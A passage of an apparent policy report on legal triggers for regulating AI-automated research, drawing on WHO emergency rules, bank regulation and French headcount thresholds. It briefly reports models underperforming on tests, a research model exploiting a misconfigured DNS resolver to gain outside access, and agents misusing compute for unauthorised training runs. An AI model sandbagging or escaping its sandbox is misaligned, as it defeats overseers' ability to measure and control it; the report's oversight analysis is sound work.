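If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would qualify because it is serious and unusual, even if nobody yet knew whether it could spread. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. WHO can also ask the government to verify reports from other sources.

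A declaration has a higher threshold. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General makes the decision after convening an Emergency Committee of outside experts and considering its advice, the affected country's information, and the scientific evidence. In July 2022, nine members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration and six supported one, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency.

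After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers. They expire after three months unless WHO renews them, and countries have no legal duty to follow them.

The low threshold for notification would suit AI research well. Rules could require a company to notify a regulator when any two of several warning signs appeared, such as a sharp rise in the compute its agents use, faster gains on a capability index, or a decision to let agents start large experiments unsupervised. The company would have to notify even if no single sign proved that progress had accelerated. The regulator could then investigate, but any formal finding would require stronger evidence.

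### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

The same regulations produced very different delays in two outbreaks.

| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO reports or learns of the outbreak | March 23, 2014 | December 31, 2019 |
| Emergency Committee first meets | August 6, 2014 | January 22, 2020 |
| Director-General declares an emergency | August 8, 2014 | January 30, 2020 |
| Days from first report to declaration | 138 | 30 |
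| Reported cases by then | About 1,700 | About 7,800 |

In the Ebola outbreak, WHO had the evidence well before it acted. The disease had reached three countries by early summer, and internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed senior officials worrying that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance that year called the delay unjustifiable. More than 11,000 people eventually died. Nothing obliged the Director-General to convene the committee by a particular date, so better measurement would not have helped much.

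In January 2020, the committee met much sooner but split over whether the new coronavirus already qualified. It reconvened a week later and recommended a declaration. Over that week, confirmed cases in China rose from fewer than 600 to about 7,700, partly because testing widened. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting.

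The panel thought the following month mattered more. Many governments waited through February to see what would happen, although WHO had already raised the highest alarm the regulations then allowed. They took the threat more seriously after March 11, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal effect under the regulations. A prompt finding therefore achieves little if nobody has agreed beforehand what it requires.

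The two cases also show the limits of an all-or-nothing declaration. In January, committee members who considered the evidence serious but incomplete had no intermediate level to recommend, and some asked for one.

### The influenza phases of 2009

WHO once had a multi-level scale for influenza, which caused the opposite problem. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was spreading from person to person and causing community outbreaks. Phase 5 required such spread in two countries in one of WHO's six regions, and phase 6, a pandemic, also required it in a second region. None of these definitions depended on how ill people became.

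WHO raised its pandemic alert for H1N1 ("swine flu") to phase 4 on April 27, 2009 and to phase 5 two days later. In May, several governments urged WHO to consider severity before raising it again, because most cases were mild. WHO waited until June 11 to declare phase 6, by which time 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases.

Governments had a financial reason to care about WHO's declaration of phase 6, because it triggered advance contracts for vaccines that Britain and some other European countries had signed. The contracts were a sensible precaution, since a government that waits for a pandemic before negotiating will get its doses late. But they tied a large expense to a measure of geographic spread. The pandemic turned out to be milder than planners had feared, and governments were left with vaccines they didn't need. France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered.

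Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger for the benefit of drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of this but said the phases were needlessly complex and lacked a consistent measure of severity. In 2013, WHO advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments rather than on its global phases.

A trigger based on the acceleration factor has a similar gap, because it measures how fast AI improves but not how dangerous the resulting models are or how well a company controls them. If a doubled pace automatically triggered an expensive duty, that duty could apply to a company whose models were improving quickly at harmless tasks. The 2009 experience supports adding a second test, based on danger or oversight, before the most expensive duties begin.

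Countries added a new level, the "pandemic emergency", in amendments that they adopted in June 2024 and that took effect for most of them in September 2025. The United States rejected them. The Director-General can declare this level when an international emergency involves a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
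- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid and better coordinated international action across government and society

The new definition corrects two faults of the old phases. It covers the consequences of the disease as well as its spread, and a high risk is enough, so the Director-General doesn't have to wait until hospitals are full. Under Anthropic's policy, an expected doubling of the pace is also enough. But the new level is higher than the existing emergency, so the committee still has nothing to recommend when the evidence is only suggestive.

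### Which parts suit AI research

| | FSOC | Basel Committee | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A firm | A firm | An event |
| Method | Judgement after a numerical screen | Formula, with rare overrides | Judgement after a notification test |
| Duty | Federal supervision, with stricter rules to follow | Extra capital, set in advance | Recommendations that do not bind |
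| Challenge | Hearing, then federal court | Depends on national law | Affected country gives its views but has no veto |
| Exit | Annual review and a vote | Annual recalculation | Director-General ends the emergency; recommendations lapse after three months |

A formula works best for deciding which companies have to report, because companies need to know in advance whether they are covered and the inputs can be simple. The EU's AI Act already combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models below it. Judgement is harder to avoid when deciding whether AI research has accelerated. METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on the method of analysis, so writing one formula into law would give a clear answer but not a more accurate one.

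Whether to designate a firm or declare an event depends on whether one company or the whole industry has sped up. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic accelerated more than the industry. Designating Anthropic alone would put the burden where the evidence of acceleration is strongest, but the company could make the same complaint as the four financial firms, and its rivals might gain from the restriction. Declaring an event would cover every company, including those whose pace had hardly changed. A law could use both, declaring an event to require more frequent reports from every frontier company and designating any company that needs closer supervision.

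Some duties should follow automatically from designation. Ebola and the idle FSOC committee show that officials may not act when they are free to do nothing, though the vaccine contracts show that automatic spending on the wrong measure can waste money. More frequent reporting is a small enough burden to impose without a further decision, but an official should have to justify a long slowdown separately.

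Companies also need a way to challenge a finding, but the duty should normally stay in force while they do. Otherwise, every company would have a reason to sue. MetLife's case took more than 14 months in the first court alone, and the company stayed designated throughout.

If officials do nothing, a health recommendation lapses, but a firm stays under FSOC's designation until the members vote to release it. For AI research, burdensome duties should lapse unless the regulator keeps justifying them with new measurements. Reporting duties should continue by default because they supply those measurements.

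### Where the comparison fails

Bank regulators have far better data than AI regulators would. Banks keep accounts under common standards, outside auditors check them, and regulators have collected the same figures for years. The Basel Committee can therefore calculate one bank's share of the world's derivatives. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) must check public information and other agencies' data before it asks a firm for new data. An AI regulator that followed this rule would find very little, and companies have no common definition of an agent's working hours or a successful task.

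Doctors, laboratories, journalists and neighbouring countries can all notice an epidemic, even if the government of the country where it began would prefer they didn't. At first, COVID-19 was almost as hard to observe from outside as AI research is, and WHO depended heavily on what Chinese authorities told it. Then travellers carried the virus abroad, Thailand confirmed a case on January 13, and other countries could study the virus for themselves.

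Research automation can continue for a long time without becoming visible in this way, since it doesn't depend on releasing a model. Staff may speak out, but only a few people at a few companies know the pace of progress. A regulator would also have no earlier cases showing how an acceleration driven by AI develops or ends, whereas FSOC could study the failures of 2008 and epidemiologists can compare a new virus with past ones.

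Dodd-Frank could give FSOC the power to designate first and leave the details for later because financial data already existed. For AI research, legislators need to require comparable records well before they grant a power to designate, or the regulator will have no baseline when it needs one.

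## How developers could avoid or manipulate a trigger

A company has a reason to report a lower number if doing so postpones a costly duty. Suppose the invented company with a $5 billion research budget spends $3.5 billion a year on compute, and a trigger would require it to give a fifth of that compute to safety work. If the trigger fires six months late, the company keeps about $350 million of compute for making its models more capable. Its net gain is smaller because safety work also has some value to the company. A duty to slow down could cost the company far more if rivals used the time to take its customers.

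In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus as putting self-improving AI at the core of its business plan. According to him, Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If he is right, a duty to slow automated research would restrict what investors are paying for.

Companies can also gain by exaggerating how fast they are automating research, since rapid automation impresses investors, customers and recruits. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong test results to publish them for marketing and those with weak results to omit some of them. A company that already spends heavily on safety might want an industry-wide trigger to fire early, because complying would cost its rivals more. A regulator therefore can't assume that every reported figure is too low.

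### Ways to change the result

| Part of the trigger | What a company could do | Measures affected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Make past progress look faster | Acceleration factor |
| Quantity | Change prices, benchmarks or the mix of tasks | Agent spending, capability index, success rates |
| Measurement date | Pause agents or postpone tests until after the date | Agent hours, compute, test scores |
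| Human control | Have staff approve whatever agents propose | Permission lists, surveys of important decisions |
| Duty | Relabel capability work as safety work | Split of compute, safety spending |
| Companies covered | Use an affiliate, a contractor or a laboratory abroad | Compute, capital share, headcount, revenue |
| Evidence | Withhold data as trade secrets | Anything an outsider has to check |

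The baseline is easy to influence because the company can retest its old models. Suppose its capability index rose from 100 to 122.5 over an 18-month baseline period (15 points a year) and then to 152.5 over the next year. Its acceleration factor is 30 ÷ 15 = 2. If the company retests the last baseline model with better agent software and it scores three points higher, the baseline slope rises to 17 points a year and the recent slope falls to 27. The factor drops to about 1.6, even though every score is genuine. An evaluator could prevent this by requiring the same software for all models, or by fixing the baseline scores before the law takes effect.

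If the rule compares each year with the one before, a company can stay below a twofold threshold by spreading its acceleration over several years. A pace that rises 90% a year never doubles within a year, but after two years it is 3.6 times the original. Under Anthropic's definition, the company also has to estimate how fast it would be moving without AI. If it raised that estimate from 1.2 to 1.3 times the old pace, the observed pace needed for a doubling would rise from 2.4 to 2.6 times the old pace, and no outsider could prove the new estimate wrong.

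A company could lower measures of use by cutting the list price of its agents or giving them harder tasks. Models may also underperform on tests, which would make any measure of capability too low.

A developer could get around a rule about what agents may do on their own by having people approve the agents' requests without properly reviewing them. An employee who approves 400 requests in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, but the company could truthfully report that a person approved every one. An inspector could check how long reviewers spend on requests and how often they refuse them, or add faulty requests to the queue and count how many are approved.

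Relabelling works because much research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, training agents not to cheat on their tasks makes them both safer and better at research. If a law required 20% of research compute to go to safety and a company already gave 5%, it could comply by reclassifying another 15% without starting any new projects. If a law gave safety work priority during a restriction, as OpenAI did with Astra, every team would have a reason to describe its work as safety.

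Moving work to an affiliate can hide it from a company's accounts. When the invented company replaced half its staff with agents, its capital share rose from 70% to 80%. If it had bought the agents' work as a service from an affiliate, the $600 million spent on agents would have counted as "other costs" and the capital share would have fallen to 68%. Agents' share of total spending on agents and wages would have been zero, rather than 55%.

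A company could run its agents on chips in another country while its researchers stayed at home, which would defeat a law that counted only domestic compute. Trade secrecy affects every measure, because outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is justified. A company with something to hide could give the same reason for its redactions as Anthropic did.

### How global banks lower their scores

The best evidence about behaviour near a threshold comes from finance. A global bank's Basel score determines how much extra capital it must hold, and most of the figures behind the score come from a single day at the end of the bank's financial year. Banks can therefore lower their scores by shrinking briefly before that day and growing again afterwards, a practice known as window-dressing.

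A small reduction can lower a bank's capital requirement by billions of euros. Suppose a bank has a score of 232, just above the threshold of 230, and holds 5% of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives (contracts that two parties trade directly, without an exchange). These derivatives have a weight of 6.67% in the formula, so they contribute about 33 points. Cutting them by a tenth for one day lowers the score to just under 229. With €800 billion in risk-weighted assets, the bank then needs €4 billion less capital.

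In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tested whether banks cut their activity at year-end to lower the scores that set their extra capital requirements. Using confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022, they compared 15 banks whose scores were usually within 40 points below a threshold with 55 banks that had less to gain. Before the capital requirement began in 2016, both groups' derivatives fell by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the fall grew to more than 20% in 2019 among banks just below a threshold and hardly changed among the others. After controlling for size, business model, capital and country, they attribute 8 percentage points of the fall to the rule. This is equivalent to derivatives with a face value of about €30 trillion, or 5% of the world total.

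The €30 trillion figure may be too high. The printed formula adds the year-end falls relative to the quarters before and after, then divides by the average of those two quarters, so a 10% dip counts as 20%. If the calculation followed this formula, the true effect is about half as large. The two groups would still differ, and the holiday season does not easily explain the difference because it affects every bank. In 2020 and 2021 the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence for repos, a form of short-term secured borrowing, was also weaker.

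Naylor and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because they shrank at year-end, and that three avoided designation altogether. The ECB (2023) points out that mismeasurement benefits some banks at the expense of others, because the formula compares them with one another. A bank that doesn't shrink at year-end looks more important than it is. A score that ranked AI companies against each other would penalise honest reporting in the same way.

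### French employers and American banks

In France, firms with 50 or more employees have had to set up a works council (a body that represents staff) and share profits with employees, among other obligations. Far more firms report 49 employees than 50. In one count of manufacturers, 416 had 49 employees and 160 had 50.

Economists took this as evidence that the law stopped firms from growing. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated the loss at less than 1% of GDP if wages could adjust, but more than 5% if they couldn't fall.

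However, many of the firms had not stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recalculated firms' sizes from payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), and the spike at 49 disappeared. About 50% of firms just below the threshold reported fewer employees than they had, compared with 70% of firms just above it. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, a pattern that careless counting would not produce.

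Employers could avoid the duty just by declaring a false size. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the reported size passed 49. The legal definition of size was complicated, so unions and employees relied on the employer's declared figure, which they could find online. The same could happen with a complicated definition of acceleration if only the company can calculate the number, because everyone else will use the company's figure.

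The Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter rules on American banks above certain sizes, such as $10 billion in assets. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below a threshold expanded their assets and loans more slowly. Banks that crossed the $10 billion threshold then grew faster, partly by buying other banks. An AI company might likewise slow down near a threshold, then speed up once it had accepted the legal obligations.

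*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses the number of banks clustered below the thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. The estimated cost was substantial, but well below what banks reported. An earlier presentation of the work (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) put it at 0.52% of annual profits for a $50 billion bank, or $4.16 million a year. Legislators should expect AI companies to overstate the cost of a trigger too.

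Other firms avoid a threshold by using partners. US law limits the debit-card fees of banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so financial technology companies work with smaller banks that can charge more. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, argues that the law therefore treats identical activity unequally. A large AI developer could similarly divide its research among start-ups that each stayed below a threshold.

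### What is known about AI developers

There is no comparable evidence about AI developers, because none has yet faced a legal duty tied to research automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, but they don't cite an example.

Some facts are consistent with avoidance but don't show that it happened. METR's objection to Anthropic's phrase "less than two" was about how informative it was, not why the company chose it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's compute threshold, but better algorithms could explain that. Anthropic also declared that it had met its own threshold, though the duties that followed were light.

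Statistics may never show whether an AI developer is underreporting its acceleration factor. The French study could detect false reports because thousands of firms were close to 50 employees, and the Basel study had 70 banks. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and one that reports a factor of 1.9 could be hiding a doubling or reporting accurately. A regulator would need a second record that is hard to alter, as payroll data were in France. Logs of the jobs that a company's chips run are the closest equivalent. Outside reviewers can't yet be relied on to catch manipulation, since METR has acknowledged that its earlier practices would not withstand a developer trying to game a review.

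### False reports and real changes

Avoidance isn't always harmful. GE Capital escaped its designation by becoming smaller and safer, which was the purpose of the rule. By contrast, French employers who misreported their staff numbers escaped their duties while keeping all their staff, which benefited only the employers.

Global banks' year-end behaviour falls between these extremes. They do hold fewer derivatives on the reporting date, but they carry the risk for most of the year, and their sudden withdrawal can disrupt markets. An AI company that paused its agents for the last week of each quarter would be doing much the same.

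A company might stay below a threshold by having people, instead of agents, decide whether to launch large training runs. If people really do make those decisions, the trigger has reduced the danger without firing, and the law should encourage this. The law should be less tolerant of a real change that only moves the danger, such as sending automated research to a contractor with weaker security. A regulator can distinguish the two by asking whether the change would make the research safer even if there were no threshold.

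### Remedies and what they cost

Averaging over time works well against temporary reductions. If a company runs three hours of agent time per hour of staff time for twelve weeks and one hour in the thirteenth, a measurement at the end of the quarter gives a ratio of 1, but the quarterly average is 2.8. There is some evidence from banking that requiring averages changes behaviour. In research that Naylor and colleagues cite, EU banks that could report a single day's figure withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in places that required daily averages.

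In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed in the Federal Register that the largest American banks use daily averages for figures they can change quickly, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for others, such as assets that are hard to value. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, had told the Basel Committee that daily or monthly averages would be a significant operational challenge and that there was little substantive evidence of window-dressing. AI companies could easily average compute and agent hours if their systems already log them, but a benchmark score exists only when someone runs the test. Averaging also delays the trigger. If the pace rises steadily, a six-month average shows the pace of three months earlier.

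The Basel Committee called window-dressing, in which banks temporarily lower their figures around reporting dates, unacceptable in 2018. It did not publish final measures against the practice in its framework for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) until October 16, 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026). On December 1, the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Eight years would be too long for an AI regulator to take to close a loophole, so legislators should base the trigger on averages over a reporting period from the start.

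Using several measures makes manipulation harder, but only if they aren't combined into a single score. The Basel score combines 13 measures, and banks can lower it by reducing whichever is easiest to change. A better rule would set a threshold for each measure and apply when any one of them, or any two, crossed it. This would require more reporting and might cause more false alarms. If each of three measures has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a rule that needs only one has a 27% chance of being triggered by mistake, while a rule that needs two has a chance of about 3%. But the one-measure rule is harder to evade. If all three measures are truly above their thresholds, a company has to suppress all three to avoid that rule, but only two to avoid the two-measure rule.

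Legislators can also reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold. The Federal Register proposal would narrow the bands that determine banks' capital, because scores tend to cluster near the top of a band. For AI, a safety allocation duty could rise by two percentage points for every 0.1 increase in the acceleration factor, reaching 20% of compute at a factor of 2. A company that lowered its factor from 2.0 to 1.9 would then free only 2% of its compute for other work, instead of 20%. However, estimates of the factor are so uncertain that companies could dispute every step.

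Group-wide counting adds up the research done anywhere by a parent company and everything it controls. California already counts affiliates' revenue this way. Group-wide counting would not cover partners that are independent of the developer, as small banks are of the financial technology companies they work with, so a law would also have to count research that others do for a developer's benefit. That could burden small contractors with reporting duties. Inspectors might also have no right to enter a laboratory abroad.

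A general anti-avoidance clause, like those in many countries' tax laws, would let a regulator disregard an arrangement whose main purpose was to escape the duty. It would cover tricks that legislators didn't foresee. But purpose is hard to prove. General Electric had business reasons for shrinking GE Capital, and an AI company would usually have some commercial reason for using a contractor. The clause would also make honest companies less sure what the law allowed.

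Regulators can use discretion instead, as bank supervisors do when they override a score. Naylor and colleagues found that banks just above a threshold shrank less at year-end than those just below it. The researchers suggest that the banks above the threshold may have expected supervisors to move them back up if they dropped below it, but did not test this. Discretion makes the result harder to predict, exposes regulators to lawsuits like MetLife's, and has no effect if officials decline to use it.

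Penalties for misreporting have to be large compared with the gain. If the invented company gains $350 million from a six-month delay and has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $700 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. In France, errors in payroll records carried heavy fines, while errors in the headcount on tax returns carried none. Only the tax figures had a spike at 49 employees. Fines may not explain the whole difference, because payroll software produced many of the payroll records automatically.

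A company could honestly report a factor of 1.5 that later turned out to be 2, and very large fines would make companies reluctant to estimate anything uncertain. The heaviest penalties should therefore apply to false records, such as a mislabelled job or a missing model, not to reasonable estimates that prove wrong.

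## What duties a trigger could impose

A trigger could require a company to do anything from filing a quarterly report to halting all its frontier research. Stricter duties usually need stronger evidence because imposing them by mistake costs more, but the cost also depends on how long the duty lasts. The hypothetical company with a $5 billion research budget would lose about $190 million of research in a two-week halt, while giving a fifth of its research compute to safety would tie up $700 million every year.

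The table gives one reasonable set of standards. As before, "plausible" means at least 10% and "clear and convincing" about 75%.

| Duty | Evidence needed | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | None beyond being a frontier company | The company leaves the frontier |
| Outside review | A doubled pace is plausible | Two reviews in a row find a doubling implausible |
| Human approval of key research decisions | Agents are able to make those decisions | Tests show that automated checks catch bad decisions as well as people do |
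| Security | Nobody can rule out that the model could automate research | Tests rule it out, or equally capable models are freely available |
| Safety allocation | A doubled pace is more likely than not | One year passes without a new finding |
| Limit on pace | The same, plus signs that oversight or defences are falling behind | An outside reviewer accepts the company's safety case |
| Halt | Clear and convincing evidence of grave danger, or a serious incident if the halt is short | The company fixes the fault, or a fixed term expires |

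### Reporting, review, approval and security

A reporting duty has to apply before there is any evidence of acceleration, because the reports supply that evidence. IFP describes two bills in Congress that would cover models used only inside a company. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to a trigger based on research automation. It would require reports on an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. That wording could exempt most research agents, since people normally tell them what to work on.

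IFP would legally require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but not how much of their research AI does. A trigger can't depend on voluntary figures, because a company could stop publishing them as it approached the threshold.

Outside review is also cheap. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic was a small price for checking a plausible doubling.

A duty of human approval would reserve some decisions for people, such as launching a large training run or giving agents wider permissions. But people can approve work they don't understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved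 the result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would give the approver more information by requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Security duties can apply on weak evidence because the theft of a model cannot be undone. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra after preliminary tests left it unable to rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The same standard would suit a model that might automate AI research, since a thief with enough chips could use it to build better models.

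### What a safety allocation duty counts

A law that requires a company to devote 20% to safety has to define the total that the 20% is taken from. The invented company spends $1 billion a year on research wages, $3.5 billion on research compute and $0.5 billion on other research costs. Suppose it also spends $2.5 billion a year on compute to serve customers.

| Total | Amount per year | 20% for safety |
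|---|---|---|
| Research wages | $1.0 billion | $200 million |
| Research compute | $3.5 billion | $700 million |
| All research spending | $5.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| All compute, including customers' | $6.0 billion | $1.2 billion |

Staff numbers are a poor measure of a company's safety effort once agents do much of the research. A company could assign half its people to safety and still give nearly all its agents to capability work. Spending covers both people and agents, but a company that runs its own models also sets their internal price, so it could meet the duty by charging its safety teams more. Compute is harder to inflate, and safety and capability research compete for it. The law should still require a minimum number of safety staff, because chips are of little use without people to direct the work. It should also count chips by the work they can do, because a company might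 otherwise give its safety teams the oldest ones.

If a company must devote a fixed share of its compute to safety, that share is best calculated from its research compute. The company would then have to devote more compute to safety if it moved chips from serving customers to running research agents. A share calculated from all its compute would stay the same after that move.

If a company has to set aside compute for safety research, the amount also has to grow with the company. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. If its compute tripled every year, that amount would be 0.7% of the total after three years. OpenAI doesn't appear to have delivered even this. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work of the team set up for this research, that OpenAI had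 repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that its compute budget had never come close to 20%. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute, but nobody outside the company had been able to check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge.

OpenAI's 2026 monitoring also costs about 20%, but OpenAI gives this as a share of the inference compute it monitors, whereas Constantin described the cost as "a fifth of the machine". If the invented company monitored $1 billion worth of inference, the monitoring would cost $200 million, or less than 6% of its research compute.

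A law has to specify whether monitoring counts towards the allocation. If it does, the $200 million of monitoring would cover more than a quarter of the company's $700 million duty without paying for any safety research. Running more agents would require more monitoring and so reduce the research the company owed. It makes more sense to treat monitoring as a running cost of agents, separate from the allocation.

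Extra compute for safety research has to be taken from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If the company raises the safety share to 20% by taking 15 percentage points from customers, they lose a third of their compute but new models arrive on time. If it takes the 15 points from capability research instead, that share falls to 35%. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so capability research slows to about 84% of its former pace.

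Gan compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, based on how much risk each option removes for the same loss of service to customers. Taking it from customers does better if they would get more than about 64% of all compute once the company had finished its frontier research. But one frontier company's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, and with a research share that large, Gan finds that taking compute from capability research does better. In Gan's more pessimistic scenario, devoting a lot of compute to safety early, and taking it from customers, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Still, the model shows that a safety allocation doesn't necessarily slow AI progress, so legislators who want it to must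 also protect the customers' share.

### Why safety and capability work are hard to separate

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a related economic model, counts alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside an AI model) and testing as safety research. All three can also make AI models more capable. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. A company could easily relabel capabilities research as safety research, because it knows far more than a regulator about what each result is worth.

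AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the July letter, proposes a way to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capability research. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the work was public. The minimum share of compute for safety would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used it all for capability research, and would rise to about 25% if the rule worked.

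If companies had to publish their safety experiments, they might keep their best code and algorithms out of them, and would then learn less about the models they actually use. The project would let auditors approve exceptions, but this would require some of the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid. As an alternative, it proposes that auditors estimate how much the safety work advances capabilities and adjust the minimum accordingly.

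### Limits on pace and halts

The AI Futures Project combines its 25% of compute for safety with a minimum of 70% for customers, which leaves 5% for capability research. By Gan's square-root rule, cutting that research from 50% of compute to 5% would slow it to about 32% of its former pace. The project assumes that safety work would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute, raising the pace to 45%. These budget rules would therefore strictly limit the pace of capability research.

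Another option in the proposal is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At the baseline pace, a company's research agents would be nine months of progress behind its newest model. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would equal 18 months of progress at the baseline pace. The rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up and has little effect if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate research have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as research.

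The project would prefer a rule that caps risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might allow 1% a month. The project acknowledges that this is enormously high. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing such a catastrophe. Assessors also probably couldn't tell 1% from 3%, because estimates of the acceleration factor vary so widely.

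A halt is easier to enforce. The government could do so by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers, although companies might stockpile training data beforehand. A short halt can follow a single incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most advanced models after September 20, when a research model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver (a service that looks up internet addresses) to get limited outside access.

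A halt ordered over a specific fault can end when the fault is fixed. An acceleration in AI research has no single fault to fix, so a halt based on acceleration should expire unless the regulator proves the danger again.

A regulator should lift a long halt in stages, because a company's capability research could restart faster than before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that safety research can continue during a pause, but a company's stock of compute also keeps growing. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the company has four times as much after a year, and its capability research restarts at twice its previous speed.

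### IFP's version of pacing

Under IFP's pacing proposal, the government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff out of that research. The company could use them to spread existing AI more widely, by serving more customers or building applications such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. It could also use them to make further automation safer, through research on the models or stronger defences in society.

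IFP leaves the thresholds to guidelines that it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draft, with advice from AI companies, chip makers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover unacceptable levels of risk, how much human oversight automated research needs, how to divide resources between capability and safety work, and how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable.

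IFP sets five tests for any policy adopted now. It should:

- target only research that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the risks turn out to be small
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that others are likely to misuse

Drafting guidelines easily passes these tests, partly because the guidelines would bind nobody. IFP doesn't think today's automation justifies moving resources, and even crossing a threshold would only lead the government to consider moving them. WHO's delay over Ebola shows the weakness of this approach, since officials who are free to wait may do so. The plan would be stronger if crossing a threshold required a public decision by a fixed date.

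### The two thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations*

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) attaches duties to two thresholds from a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

A company reaches the automation threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. This is roughly the point at which AI doubles the effective workforce. By Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, Anthropic had probably crossed it by mid-2026. Clymer and colleagues label the threshold as the point when agents "automate most internal research and engineering", though the definition is much less demanding than the label. They recommend that by this point a developer should thoroughly understand how it trains its models and how it establishes that they are safe. It should also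 be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

AI reaches the acceleration threshold when agents could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities rapidly, perhaps within a year, with little compute and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The paper defines "little compute" as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, a figure so large that it may be a mistake. By this point, a developer should rapidly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. The developer should also be able to protect its software from well-resourced attackers and from the AI itself.

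Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They want the safeguards in place before a company crosses either threshold, because most safeguards take more than two years to prepare. This lead time is a good argument against any law whose duties begin only at the threshold. Disclosure to governments should come much earlier than the acceleration threshold, since it takes little effort and a government needs the information to prepare.

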